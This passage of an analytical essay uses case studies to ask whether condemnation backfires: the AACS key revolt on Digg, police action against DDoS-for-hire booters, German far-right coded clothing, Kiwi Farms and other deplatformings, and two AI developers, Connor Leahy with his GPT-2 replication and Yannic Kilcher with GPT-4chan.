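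One letter went to Digg, a site with 16 million readers a month where users voted on links. On its lawyers' advice, the company deleted posts containing the key, and on 1 May it told its users why. CITP Blog's *Digg Users Revolt Over AACS Key*, written at Princeton the next day, describes users submitting the key faster than staff could remove it, until links to it filled the front page. By nine on the evening of 1 May, Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, had posted the key himself and promised to stop the deletions whatever the consequences.

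Writers Write's *HD-DVD Processing Code Spreads Despite Attempts to Stop It* (2007) reports that Google found 32,000 web pages containing the key on 2 May and 57,200 later that day. By that Friday, the BBC was reporting almost 700,000. Google's totals are rough, and another search on the morning of 2 May had already returned nearly 300,000, so the rate of growth is uncertain. A commenter at CITP Blog also noticed people adding the key to unrelated videos and auctions to attract searches, so some of the pages had nothing to do with the protest. Still, the key had been public for almost three months without attracting much attention, and it became famous within a day of Digg's announcement. If the aim was to limit the number of copies, this was a very clear backfire.

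It is less clear that more people copied films. Using the key took expertise and special software, and it did not work on discs made with the new keys. In *HD-DVD Processing Keys Getting Some Late Play* (2007), a blogger who had written about the key in February asked why the trade group would go after Digg over old news. Hackers extracted the replacement key within weeks, but they had been working on the encryption since before the letters went out, so they did not need the revolt to motivate them.

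Reactance probably explains the flood of posts on Digg itself. Many users already knew of the key, so they were not just passing on news. James Bertelson, an engineer quoted in the article that The Tech reprinted, said that most people saw it as a free speech issue, against an industry that expected to get its way because it could afford expensive lawyers. He had made a page containing only the number, disguised so that only insiders would recognise it, and nearly 5,000 people voted for it. Voting for someone else's defiance takes little effort, and it is an example of the vicarious restoration of freedom that reactance theory predicts. One commenter at CITP Blog thought that users were angrier about the deletion of threads discussing the censorship than about losing the key, and said those deletions violated Digg's purpose.

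Publicity better explains the spread beyond Digg. The site accounted for about 1 per cent of American web traffic, according to eWeek's *Unpacking the Digg-AACS Controversy*, so a story that filled its front page reached many people with no view on encryption. The blogger with the old article got a burst of visitors because his post came first in Google's results. Status also played some part. Keith Burgon, a musician, improvised a song from the digits that got more than 45,000 plays on YouTube, and Bertelson's disguise was a joke for people who already knew about the code. But the thousands who only pasted the number could hardly have impressed anyone by doing so. A post on CITP Blog suggested that Rose sided with his users mainly to protect his business.

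### Attacks for hire

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. A month of attacks typically costs $10 to $20. Many customers are gamers who want to knock an opponent out of a match, and teenagers have used booters to disrupt online exams. Using a booter takes no technical skill, and The Record's *UK National Crime Agency reveals it ran fake DDoS-for-hire sites* ranks such attacks among the least sophisticated forms of cybercrime. Most operators earn little, although a service called vDOS reportedly took in more than $600,000 in two years.

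Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, measured how police action affected the number of attacks. Their data were five years of attacks recorded by decoy machines that attackers had unwittingly recruited, and the running totals that booters display to attract customers. They used the long-term trend and the time of year to estimate how many attacks to expect each week, then looked for periods when the number was well below that. They found five that matched known events.

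| Event | Change in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Takedown of the booter Webstresser, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing over the Mirai attacks, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI arrests and seizure of 15 web addresses, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

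The longest effect came when HackForums, a large meeting place for amateur hackers, closed the section where booters advertised. Its owner banned them after a telephone call with an FBI agent, and customers could no longer easily find a booter or learn from each other which ones worked. The FBI's operation in December 2018 closed two of the three largest booters, and attacks did not start growing again until March, when one of the two returned under a similar name. Court cases were less reliable. Attacks fell around the time of the Mirai sentencing, but other events may have contributed, and other sentences had no visible effect.

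This method is better at detecting interventions that worked than ones that backfired. Collier and colleagues added a term to their worldwide model wherever attacks dropped well below the forecast, so an arrest that provoked more attacks would not have appeared in the table. When they examined countries separately, they found that attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 per cent for four weeks after the Webstresser takedown, which they attribute to reprisals against the Dutch police who had led the operation. After the journalist Brian Krebs exposed vDOS in 2016 and police arrested its alleged operators, someone hit his website with what was reportedly the largest attack recorded until then. Some attackers clearly do respond to pressure with defiance, but they were too few, or gave up too quickly, to outweigh the customers who stopped.

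Britain's National Crime Agency tried a gentler approach. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google advertisements telling people in Britain who searched for booters that such attacks are illegal. According to Professional Security, the agency aimed the advertisements at young men. Collier and colleagues compared attacks on British and American targets, assuming that most attackers go after people in their own country. In 2017 the trend line for attacks had a slope of 3.2 in Britain and 5.3 in the United States (a higher number means faster growth). While the advertisements ran, the American slope rose to 6.8 and the British one fell to −0.1. If the British slope had risen as much as the American one, it would have been 4.7.

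The comparison between the two countries could mislead because a British court sentenced a 19-year-old in the vDOS case in the same month that the advertisements began. However, the study found that attacks on Britain stayed low for only three weeks after that sentence, whereas the flat trend lasted until August, when attacks spiked and growth resumed. The advertisements seem to have worked while they ran and for a month or two afterwards.

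Collier and colleagues doubt that customers weighed the risk of punishment in the way classical deterrence theory describes. They think the booter trade relied on a common belief that the attacks do little harm and are effectively legal. The advertisements contradicted this belief just as newcomers were looking for their first booter. Existing customers may not have changed their behaviour at all.

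Other online criminals have responded differently. Collier and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Isak Ladegaard, who found that heavily reported prison sentences seemed to increase the revenue of online drug markets. The news may have advertised those markets to people who wanted drugs but hadn't known where to buy them.

### Bigger takedowns, shorter effects

In December 2022 American, British and Dutch police began a much larger campaign by seizing the web addresses of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 they seized those of 11 booters, nine of which they had already seized once. The British agency also set up fake booters that registered would-be customers and then warned them about the law. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) tracked the results using four sets of attack records, traffic to the seized sites, and posts on forums and Telegram.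 Some of the researchers had helped to plan the operation, which makes their modest verdict more convincing.

After the first seizures, attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent, but they recovered within about six weeks. Even that drop may overstate the effect of the seizures, since two of the four data sets also show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The second round had no clear effect on the number of attacks. Of the 48 booters seized in the first round, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, and all 11 seized in the second round came back.

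The customers were less persistent than the operators. The booters that returned after the first round drew 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than before, even though most had kept nearly the same name. After the second round, traffic to the surviving booters recovered within two weeks, and Vu and colleagues infer that a smaller and more committed group of customers remained. Miller similarly predicted that stigma in AI research would drive out the people who mind it most and then have little effect on those who remain. New booters, which the police had not targeted, probably supplied many of the attacks that followed.

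Attitudes may have changed for longer. Five years earlier, users of HackForums had mostly mocked the British police as incompetent, but after the takedowns some wrote about their fear of arrest, and the claim that booters are legal became much rarer. Few posts dealt with this, and the agency's staff had prompted some of the discussion by posting there. Two operators openly gave up, offering their web addresses and code for sale or looking for freelance programming work. Another 21 of the first 48 just disappeared.

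The effect of the takedowns mostly wore off, but the evidence as a whole does not show that they backfired. In one set of records, attacks later rose above their level before the seizures, though they had been growing for years and vary a good deal with the season.

### Why programmers defied one ban and customers heeded the other

Unlike the people who copied the disc codes, who were defending a principle, booter customers relied on excuses. Operators call their product a tool for testing whether a website can withstand heavy traffic, and customers could tell themselves that nobody gets into trouble for using it. Sykes and Matza would recognise these as the kind of excuses people need when they still accept the rule they are breaking. An advertisement can undermine such an excuse with one fact. The same fact would have had no effect on Touretzky, because he already knew what the court had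 ruled and thought the ruling wrong.

Skill also separates the two cases, though less clearly. Schoen's poem was hard to write, and programmers could admire it whatever they thought of the studios. Buying an attack takes 20 dollars and no skill. Even the people who keep the servers running get little credit for work that Collier and colleagues, in a presentation, call "tedious and low-status". So a customer who stopped after a police warning gave up very little esteem. But skill can't have been essential to the revolt on Digg, where most people only had to paste a number.

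The two cases differ less clearly in who objected. Film studios and police are both outsiders to hackers, so an outsider's hostility is not enough to make a ban backfire. Both sites also gave way to outsiders, Digg after a lawyer's letter and HackForums after a call from the FBI. Digg's users took this as a betrayal and overran the site. When HackForums closed its attack-for-hire section, attacks fell for 13 weeks, and some users moved to a new forum that attracted fewer than 800 members. Terman's theory that pressure works best from within a relationship fits HackForums but not Digg.

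The objections did differ in how they were delivered. Digg deleted posts publicly, and each deletion gave users something to repost. The British advertisements reached people one at a time, without accusing them or giving them an audience to impress. After a takedown in 2024, the National Crime Agency sent users a message ending "We are watching you. Is it worth it?", which threatens them but leaves the decision to them.

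The audiences also differed. Most visitors to the seized booters were probably casual customers, since three-quarters of the internet addresses went to only one of the sites and hardly any visitors hid their location. Many were young, and the National Crime Agency says that booters feature in about a quarter of referrals to its team that steers people away from cybercrime. DeCSS had a core of committed programmers behind it. Digg had both committed and merely curious users, but there the curious added to the defiance because they could join in with a click.

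### The price of defiance

A simpler explanation for the contrast is that the disc key was a short number that anyone could paste in a few seconds, and each copy was as good as the original. The risk was also small because thousands of people were doing it, and the law professor Chris Sprigman told the New York Times that the industry had no realistic way to pursue them all. A booter needs servers, a web address, a means of payment and a steady supply of customers who can find it. Police can target any of these, and the operator has to keep replacing them.

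Small inconveniences put off many booter customers. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 per cent of the vDOS customers who had paid that way switched to Bitcoin, according to research that Collier and colleagues cite. Paying had become more awkward for the rest, but they faced no new moral argument or risk of arrest. If the inconvenience was enough to make them give up, the calm response to the takedowns may be weak evidence of their values.

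However, the ease of copying doesn't fully explain why the key spread. It was just as easy to paste in March 2007 as in May, but few people outside technology sites did so in March. People also needed a motive, whether anger at the deletions or the news that the key existed. Because pasting took so little effort, a mild and passing motive was enough to produce hundreds of thousands of copies. The haiku is harder to explain this way, because Schoen went to far more trouble than he needed to if he only wanted to spread the code.

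Open-weight models combine features of both cases. Someone who posts a model's weights once and can rely on admirers to copy the file is much like the people who mirrored DeCSS, and can appeal to the same belief that publishing code is speech. But the files are far larger than a 32-character key, so he depends more on companies willing to host them. Someone who sells access to a model without safeguards has to keep servers running and collect payments every month, as a booter operator does, and may lose most of his customers each time he has to move.

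## Extremist groups: banned symbols and removed forums

Programmers admired the cleverest copies of DeCSS for their skill. Extremist groups define themselves against the mainstream, so a rebuke from a court or government could earn a member esteem without any show of skill. If official condemnation raises anyone's standing, it should do so in these groups. Interview research on far-right youth in Germany suggests that forbidden symbols attract some people, but it can't show how many. Studies of online groups that lost their forums or leaders have better quantitative data, and they usually find that the audience is smaller afterwards and sometimes more hostile.

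### Germany's banned symbols

German law generally forbids people to display or distribute the swastika, SS symbols or the Nazi salute, except for purposes such as teaching and research. Offenders can go to prison. According to DW's *Fashion against fascism* (2026), sellers of far-right clothing get round the law with abbreviations, such as HTLR for Hitler.

The American sociologist Cynthia Miller-Idriss came across this trade in 2009 while looking for a cover photograph for another book. Photographers who follow far-right marches showed her ten years of pictures, in which shaved heads and bomber jackets had given way to clothes that could have come from Abercrombie and Fitch. She wrote about the change in *The Extreme Gone Mainstream* (2018). In Fletcher Forum's *An Interview with Professor Cynthia Miller-Idriss*, she dates the commercial side of this change to 2002, when the brand Thor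 Steinar appeared with a logo that combined two banned symbols. The company won the lawsuits over the logo by arguing that the combination was a new symbol that no longer referred directly to the banned organisation. More than a dozen brands now sell clothes of this kind, and schools often ban them.

Miller-Idriss collected almost 3,000 images, and in 2013 and 2014 she showed some of them to 51 young people training for building trades at two schools on the edge of Berlin. *Extrême mode* (Laumond, 2018), a French review of her book, reports that only two of the 51 had ever belonged to an extremist group, but 17 had classmates or acquaintances in one, and 25 owned clothes from a brand associated with the far right.

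Many of them enjoyed the provocation. Miller-Idriss describes the codes as a game in which young people keep finding ways around whatever adults forbid. In a CNN article, she gives the example of a purple T-shirt that says "MY FAVORITE COLOR IS WHITE", which a pupil can pass off to his teacher as a joke about the shirt. Almost all her interviewees laughed when she showed them a stick figure hanging from a noose, with a slogan that played on the name of an anti-racist concert. A 16-year-old nationalist told her that the right clothes could get someone into underground concerts where nobody knew him yet.

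So far this resembles Albert Cohen's account of gang boys, who won esteem from each other by reversing respectable standards. But Laumond notes that the codes also appeal to young people because they can signal to the far-right scene while avoiding the strong stigma of belonging to it. If outsiders' contempt simply raised their standing, they would have no reason to hide from it. They apparently wanted insiders to recognise them and teachers not to, so the stigma still did them some harm.

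Most of the 51 young people could not read the more obscure codes. Only three understood a shirt showing a passenger ship and the words "Sweet Home Madagascar", which refers to a Nazi plan to deport Europe's Jews to the island. Yet *What Makes a Symbol Far Right?* (Miller-Idriss, 2019) reports that young people who misread the codes still knew which brands their schools banned. A pupil could therefore learn from a school ban that a shirt was rebellious even when the design meant nothing to him, much as a player can learn from an 18+ label which games are violent.

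Miller-Idriss concluded that bans sometimes backfire by making the far right more appealing. After the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, she came to think that bans can also make vulnerable students feel safer and show what a school or university stands for, though she still doubts that they weaken the far right.

Her interviews are good evidence of what the clothes mean to people who wear them. They can't establish that the bans backfired, because nobody knows how many young Germans would wear far-right symbols if the law allowed it. According to Williams (2018), in *Book Review*, both schools had a history of far-right students and only two of the participants were female, so the results can't show how common the attraction is either. In his EuropeNow review, *The Extreme Gone Mainstream by Cynthia Miller-Idriss*, Bart Bonikowski wondered whether the legal ban made coded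 clothing more alluring than it would be in other countries. Answering that would require a comparison with a country that has no ban.

The United States offers a rough comparison, since displaying a swastika is legal there. Still, in 2015 the American far right began turning a cartoon frog called Pepe into an emblem, and later invented a half-joking religion and an imaginary country around him. Hillary Clinton denounced Pepe, and the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, added him to its database of hate symbols. Clinton's attack may have made the joke more enjoyable, but the far right had adopted the frog before she objected. People evidently use coded symbols even without a legal ban, so the German ban probably explains the form of the codes better than it explains why people enjoy them.

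The sellers have been much less defiant than their slogans suggest, and have behaved like businesses protecting their income. Since 2021 campaigners have registered six trademarks on far-right codes and business names, so shops that sell goods under them risk having to pay compensation. DW reports that shops withdrew the first item within about 30 minutes of the announcement, and later ones within ten. Simon Knittel, one of the campaigners, said the sellers did not want to lose a court case. The shops gave up little, since each had more than 1,000 other products, and no one seems to have checked whether customers just bought goods with a different code.

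### Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is an online forum whose members harass people they dislike, often transgender, disabled or autistic people, some of whom have killed themselves. In August 2022 a member sent police to the home of a Canadian trans activist with a false report of murder. On 22 August she began a Twitter campaign to make Cloudflare stop protecting the forum from denial-of-service attacks. Cloudflare stopped 12 days later and other companies followed, including several of the roughly 15 networks at the top level of the internet. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) tracked the effects using the forum's 10.1 million posts, its Telegram channels, tweets from the campaign and estimates of web traffic.

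The 12 days before Cloudflare acted come closest to testing condemnation without removal, although a denial-of-service attack and a blocked connection also interrupted the forum in that time. Two days into the campaign, established members' posts became clearly more abusive, as scored by Google software that rates the toxicity of text, but the scores returned to normal within days. Vu and colleagues think the campaign also drew more people into the forum's discussions. But their totals imply that about 30 people a day posted there for the first time during those 12 days, compared with about 37 a day in the previous seven weeks, so the campaign doesn't seem to have sped up recruitment.

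Cloudflare's withdrawal on 3 September caused a brief Streisand effect. Searches for the forum rose sevenfold and its traffic doubled the next day, then both fell sharply. The forum went offline for a week in September and another in October, then ran fairly steadily from 30 October, eight weeks after the withdrawal. Its operator wrote his own protection software and moved the site to a hosting company he had founded. By then the campaigners had mostly stopped tweeting about it, and the activist had announced that Kiwi Farms was dead and that she was moving on.

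At the end of the year the forum had about half its earlier posts, traffic and active users. About 87 per cent of casual members left, compared with half of the core members, the 9 per cent who had written some 80 per cent of the posts. Core members who stayed wrote about three posts a day, down from 3.5, so even they did not respond by posting more.

Some 1,500 newcomers arrived after Cloudflare's withdrawal. For two weeks their toxicity scores were more than double the usual level and well above those of established members, then gradually fell to the established members' level. Vu and colleagues suggest that the publicity recruited these newcomers. But over the rest of the year only about 13 new usernames appeared a day, roughly a third of the rate before the campaign, and the forum's two weeks offline explain little of the drop. The publicity brought many visitors, but few seem to have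 become members.

The campaign did not backfire on these measures, although it failed to close the forum. Vu and colleagues had no data on what members did to their victims offline, so it is unknown whether the campaign spared anyone from harassment.

### Where a removed audience goes

Kiwi Farms controlled its own software and backups, so its operator could rebuild it. A group on a social network can't do that when the company closes its page. In 2015 Reddit closed several of its forums for harassment, the best known being r/fatpeoplehate and the racist r/CoonTown. *You can't stay here*, by Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, studied the result with more than 100 million posts and comments. The researchers used software to extract the vocabulary of the banned forums, then compared how much hate speech former members used before and after the closure. Vice reports that more accounts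 than expected stopped using Reddit, and those that stayed drastically reduced their hate speech.

Reactance theory would predict the opposite for people who have just lost a freedom they cared about. But the members who left may have been the angriest, and the study had no data on what they wrote on other sites.

Parler, a social network popular with the American right, went offline after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. University of Pennsylvania's *Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* describes a study of the effects, based on records from Nielsen, which tracks what people do online. The study used difference in differences, a method that compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Activity on Parler fell, but activity on sites such as Gab and Rumble rose by almost exactly as much, so measuring only Parler would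 have made the removal look like a success.

While Kiwi Farms was closed, its users went to the forum's own Telegram channels, and they came back when it reopened. They did not move to its main rival, Lolcow Farm, where activity hardly changed. The fall by half is therefore more likely to be a real loss, though some people could have gone to places nobody measured. ADL (2023) tracked the popularity rankings of four websites that internet companies had dropped and also found losses. Rankings could fall at once, took longer to recover when the removal came as a surprise, and sometimes never recovered, even though the administrators of all four sites worked to stay online.

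People whom a large platform bans can also become more loyal to a small one. In *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023) matched 15 million posts on Gettr, a right-leaning alternative to Twitter, with 12 million tweets. People whom Twitter had banned were more likely to keep using Gettr than people who had accounts on both, although the two groups posted similar things. Defiance might explain this, but so would the fact that the banned users could not return to Twitter.

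### Whether the people who stay become more extreme

A group can shrink while its average member becomes more abusive. Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined this in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020). Reddit had imposed sanctions on r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, and r/Incels, for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Both communities set up their own websites and urged members to move there. The researchers looked for abrupt changes in the communities around the date of the move and tracked how individual users' behaviour changed.

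According to a summary by Vu and colleagues, members of The_Donald posted less on their new site, but their posts showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. Sites that replaced r/Incels later grew rapidly, so a drop in audience doesn't always last.

Average abuse per member can rise simply because milder members leave first. Suppose that a forum has 100 members, ten of whom write five abusive posts a day while the other 90 write one each. Together they write 140 abusive posts a day, or 1.4 per member. If half of the ten heavy posters leave, along with 87 per cent of the others, as at Kiwi Farms, about five heavy posters and 12 light ones remain. They write 37 abusive posts a day, or 2.2 per member. The average has risen by more than half, although nobody's behaviour has changed and the forum produces about a quarter as much abuse as before.

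Following individuals avoids this problem, so the change among The_Donald's members probably reflects more than the departure of moderates. But Reddit's sanctions may not have radicalised the members who moved. Reddit's rules stopped applying to them when they left, and some may have begun to write what they already thought. Reactance, looser rules and the company of more committed people would all make the posts harsher, and the study can't easily separate these causes because the changes happened at the same time.

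Facebook's removals of hate-group members are more informative because most of the audience stayed on the same platform under the same rules. Thomas and Wahedi (2023), in *Disrupting hate*, used difference in differences to measure how six operations to remove known members of banned hate organisations affected the organisations' remaining audience. On average, the audience saw and produced less hateful content, and people on the edge of the network also engaged with it less. Those closest to the removed members initially reacted with a brief backlash.

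This is roughly what we would expect to see if the average effect were small and a few people were defiant. In this case the defiance faded, perhaps because nobody remained to organise it. But the operator of Kiwi Farms stayed throughout and sent more than 100 announcements telling users where to find the site. Vu and colleagues think removing a forum is unlikely to work unless someone can arrest, deter or exhaust the people who keep it running.

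If harm depends on the total amount of abuse, and removing a group halves its activity, the removal does net harm only if the group becomes more than twice as abusive per post. None of these studies found a lasting increase that large. This calculation is less reassuring when one person can do the harm alone, as in the example of the five developers.

### Nobody measured prestige

The original worry was that condemnation makes a person more admired, and neither audience size nor abusiveness measures admiration. A forum's operator can lose most of his visitors but become a hero to those who remain, or gain visitors who come to laugh at him. To measure admiration, a researcher would have to find out whom members respect and whether a person rose in their opinion after outsiders attacked him.

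The closest thing to a measure of status in the Kiwi Farms data is the number of other members each user shares a discussion with. It rose for both core and casual members after the Twitter campaign began. But people who argue in the same thread don't necessarily admire each other, and a crisis that everyone wants to discuss would raise the number anyway. The operator's announcements on Telegram attracted thousands of emoji reactions, which might show support, but his followers had no other way to reply at that point.

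Reporting published by Princeton University describes a young influencer whose videos have helped the AfD, a far-right German party, attract young men. He is proud to be a provocateur, treats his posts as a business, and says he found a niche nobody else was filling. Critics who denounce him may be giving him what he wants. But we can't tell from his account whether he gained followers because people condemned him or because they liked his jokes, and a professional provocateur has a reason to say he enjoys criticism.

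### How lawful developers differ

Most developers who defy AI safety norms are not extremists, and they usually act lawfully. The German evidence, by contrast, concerns symbols that people can be imprisoned for using, and Kiwi Farms had a long record of harassment. Companies have much less reason to cut off a developer who has broken no law. Even with Kiwi Farms, Cloudflare first said it would rather act on a court order than on public opinion, and it changed its position only when it saw an "immediate threat to human life". Few model releases pose such an obvious emergency.

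Developers also tend to have more to lose than committed extremists. Many have ordinary jobs and friends who know nothing of their online quarrels, which makes them more like the casual members who abandoned Kiwi Farms than the core who waited for it to return. If this comparison holds, disapproval should discourage more of them. But a developer who has done nothing illegal has more reason to resent critics who treat him like a neo-Nazi, and bystanders are more likely to side with him than with the people who run a harassment forum.

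Audience size also matters less for a model than for a forum. Harassment campaigns need participants, so a forum that loses half its members has probably lost some of its power to hurt people. A dangerous model with half as many downloads may do almost as much harm, because one malicious user is enough to cause it and copies usually survive after a host removes the original.

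## Two lone developers: a copy of GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4chan in 2022

Connor Leahy and Yannic Kilcher are more like the developers whom safety campaigners hope to restrain than hackers or forum members are. Each trained a language model outside the big laboratories, worked under his own name and had a reputation in the field to gain or lose. In 2019 Leahy announced that he would publish a copy of a model that OpenAI was withholding, but he dropped the plan within a week, after people talked to him. In 2022 Kilcher released a model trained on hateful posts, and hundreds of researchers condemned him by name. These cases don't show that courtesy works and shaming doesn't, because Leahy's critics reached him before his planned release, while Kilcher's reached him after his model was out.

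### Why Leahy wanted to publish

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the company feared the model would be used for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse on social media. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) called the limited release an experiment in responsible disclosure. OpenAI then published larger versions, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, in stages over nine months.

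On 6 June 2019 Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had copied the largest version of GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he promised to publish his copy on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to". He had spent about 200 hours and between 600 and 800 euros on the project.

Toby Shevlane later interviewed Leahy for *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work. According to Shevlane, Leahy distrusted authority, thought of himself as a "curious hacker" and assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. Leahy said OpenAI had turned GPT-2 into something magical and scary, which made copying it cool and likely to attract attention. As he put it, if "you make something off limits, you make it more enticing".

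This sounds like reactance mixed with a wish for status, but nobody had condemned Leahy at that point. OpenAI had only declined to publish its own model. His account is evidence that withholding a model can attract a defiant person, but it doesn't show whether condemning him would have done the same. Leahy also thought the mystique would have discouraged established people in universities and companies from copying GPT-2. If he was right, the warning restrained people who were already cautious and attracted an outsider, as in the example of the five developers.

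OpenAI's warning also gave GPT-2 some publicity among people who might misuse it. Solaiman and colleagues monitored online forums, found people discussing harmful uses, and attributed the discussion to the news coverage. It had declined by mid-May, and the people involved knew too little about machine learning to do much.

Google's commercial interest did at least as much as Leahy's rebelliousness to make his copy of GPT-2 possible. His machines were too weak for the largest version, and he told Shevlane that he had "basically given up" when a Google research programme asked him for feedback on its hardware. He mentioned what he was trying to build, and Google lent him a far more powerful system for free. He valued the computing he used at about $43,000. Another student who copied GPT-2 with Google's help told Shevlane that the company wanted researchers to publish work that showed off its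 chips.

### The conversations that changed his mind

Leahy emailed OpenAI when he published his announcement. By the next day he was on a video call with Jack Clark, who ran the company's policy team, and some of the researchers behind GPT-2. Shevlane reports that Clark was understanding and gave more detail about possible misuse, with examples from Russian disinformation during the annexation of Crimea. Leahy had imagined OpenAI as a behemoth, but found that the people there were "just dudes". After the call, he was more worried about the harms but still inclined to publish.

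Leahy then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Shevlane calls Buck and whose work Leahy greatly admired. Buck conceded that publishing this model would not do much damage, but he was worried about later and far more powerful systems, whose makers would need time to check that they were safe. He argued that such checks would be easier if researchers got used to respecting a colleague's decision to wait. Leahy changed his mind at once. On 13 June, a week after his announcement, he published a second essay, "The Hacker Learns to Trust", and said at the start that he would not release the model.

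He later told Shevlane that he wanted researchers who were unsure about a model's dangers to be able to take their time without anyone making fun of them. In 2019, he said, the norm was still "publish everything or we will make fun of you", and he had been part of the problem. The disapproval he described therefore came from people who favoured openness and was aimed at those who were cautious. He also did not want to become famous as the first person who refused to cooperate.

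That last reason, like his original one, is about reputation. A week earlier he had expected people to admire him for copying GPT-2, and now he worried about how they would remember him for publishing it. He thought most people who responded to his announcement wanted him to go ahead, so he gave up some approval by stopping. He apparently cared more about the opinion of the researchers he respected. This fits Terman's finding that governments respond better to critics with whom they have a relationship worth keeping.

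Courtesy alone did not persuade Leahy, since Clark was courteous and Leahy still meant to publish. Buck made a different argument and belonged to an institute Leahy admired, and either might have changed his mind. Leahy replied seriously to comments that were mostly snide, so he might have listened to Buck's argument even if it had come with insults, though some people have guessed that he would then have published out of spite. The criminological theory of reintegrative shaming, in which critics disapprove of an act but still accept the person, may not fit this case, because Clark and Buck hardly shamed Leahy at all.

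Most of this comes from Leahy's recollection, which may make his change of mind seem neater than it was. Solaiman and colleagues confirm only that he intended to publish and decided not to after talking with researchers.

### The copy was a poor one

A less flattering explanation is that Leahy withheld the model to protect his reputation, because it turned out to be much worse than the original. In the notes accompanying his code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, he wrote that he had failed to match GPT-2's full performance and didn't know why. He had announced the copy with a 35-minute essay about its significance. Publishing the model would have exposed its weakness, and withholding it on principle made him look responsible.

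However, Leahy did not hide the failure. He published a short evaluation of the model on the day he announced his decision. He said then that learning of its weakness had, if anything, tempted him to publish the model, because a poor model could do less harm. When OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 in November, he published his own version and labelled it "inferior". If he had mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment, he could have quietly deleted it, although by November few people had any reason to compare the two.

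Leahy's decision not to release his copy was easier because the copy was weak. He gave up some attention, but nobody was waiting to build a product on his model or offering to pay for it. He might have found Buck's argument harder to accept if the copy had worked. So his decision is good evidence that someone who enjoys defiance can change his mind, but weaker evidence that he will do so when he has a lot to lose.

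It also made little difference to who could get such a model. On 22 August, about seven weeks after the date Leahy had set, two graduate students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, published a copy of roughly the same quality as the original. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being difficult to copy. Shevlane reports that Google's programme had supplied the students with about $500,000 worth of computing, though Gokaslan thought a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. Google asked them to publish quietly because Leahy's project had attracted too much attention. The students had emailed some of GPT-2's designers for technical advice but got no reply.

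The students published their model although nobody had condemned them, so the absence of criticism did not prevent publication either. A team at the software company Salesforce released an even larger model in September. Someone at OpenAI told Shevlane that the number of similar models contributed to the company's decision to publish the largest GPT-2 in November. Leahy's restraint could not have prevented these releases, because many people had the necessary skills and Google was willing to lend them the machines. He thought most people who had studied AI as undergraduates could have built a similar model with the same computing power.

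Fear of disapproval seems to have worked better on companies. Shevlane heard at OpenAI that the chip-maker Nvidia withheld a large model to avoid bad publicity. AI21, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger but followed OpenAI's timetable out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the problem. Hugging Face, which strongly supported open publication, also agreed not to release a larger version before OpenAI did. These companies had customers whose opinion mattered and managers who could stop a release, whereas nobody had that authority over Leahy or the students at Brown.

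Leahy did not turn against open models in general. The Open Source Initiative's *Episode 3* introduces him as a founder of EleutherAI, a research collective. VentureBeat reported that EleutherAI was building an open counterpart to GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, with computing from a cloud company that wanted to offer the result to its customers. In July 2021, on The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 038*, he discussed GPT-J, the open model that Kilcher used for his experiment a year later.

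### A model trained on 4chan

Kilcher made popular videos explaining AI research. He retrained GPT-J on more than three years of posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where many users express racist, antisemitic and misogynist views. The new model, GPT-4chan, imitated the posts well. He then connected it to bots that posted on /pol/ as if they were people. The bots wrote more than 30,000 posts in a few days, 15,000 of them within 24 hours.

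On 3 June 2022 Kilcher released a video about the experiment and uploaded the model to Hugging Face, which by then hosted models for other developers. In the video he called GPT-4chan "the most horrible model on the internet". The fullest account is a 2022 article in The Gradient by Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford doctoral student who later signed the letter against Kilcher.

| Date in 2022 | Event |
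|---|---|
| 3 June | Kilcher releases the video and the model |
| 6 June | Downloads have already passed 1,000 |
| 7 June | Hugging Face restricts access |
| By 10 June | Hugging Face has closed access, after more than 1,400 downloads |
| 21 June | Percy Liang and Rob Reich circulate a letter condemning the deployment |
| 5 July | The letter has 360 signatures |

Within hours of the video, Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, objected to Hugging Face hosting the model. KCramer had opened a discussion on the model's page, *Decision to Post*, by asking why Kilcher released the bots. Oakden-Rayner argued there that no ethics board would approve an experiment on unwitting people, many of them teenagers. Oakden-Rayner wanted Hugging Face to make people register and describe their project before using the model, as medical researchers often must before using sensitive data.

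Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, replied that the company had decided after much internal debate to keep the model, provided that Kilcher's documentation and video warned of its faults and that visitors could not try it out on the page itself. Delangue thought the model could help researchers study the worst parts of the web, although he called the posting on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate". He added that his staff were working on a way to restrict access to such models.

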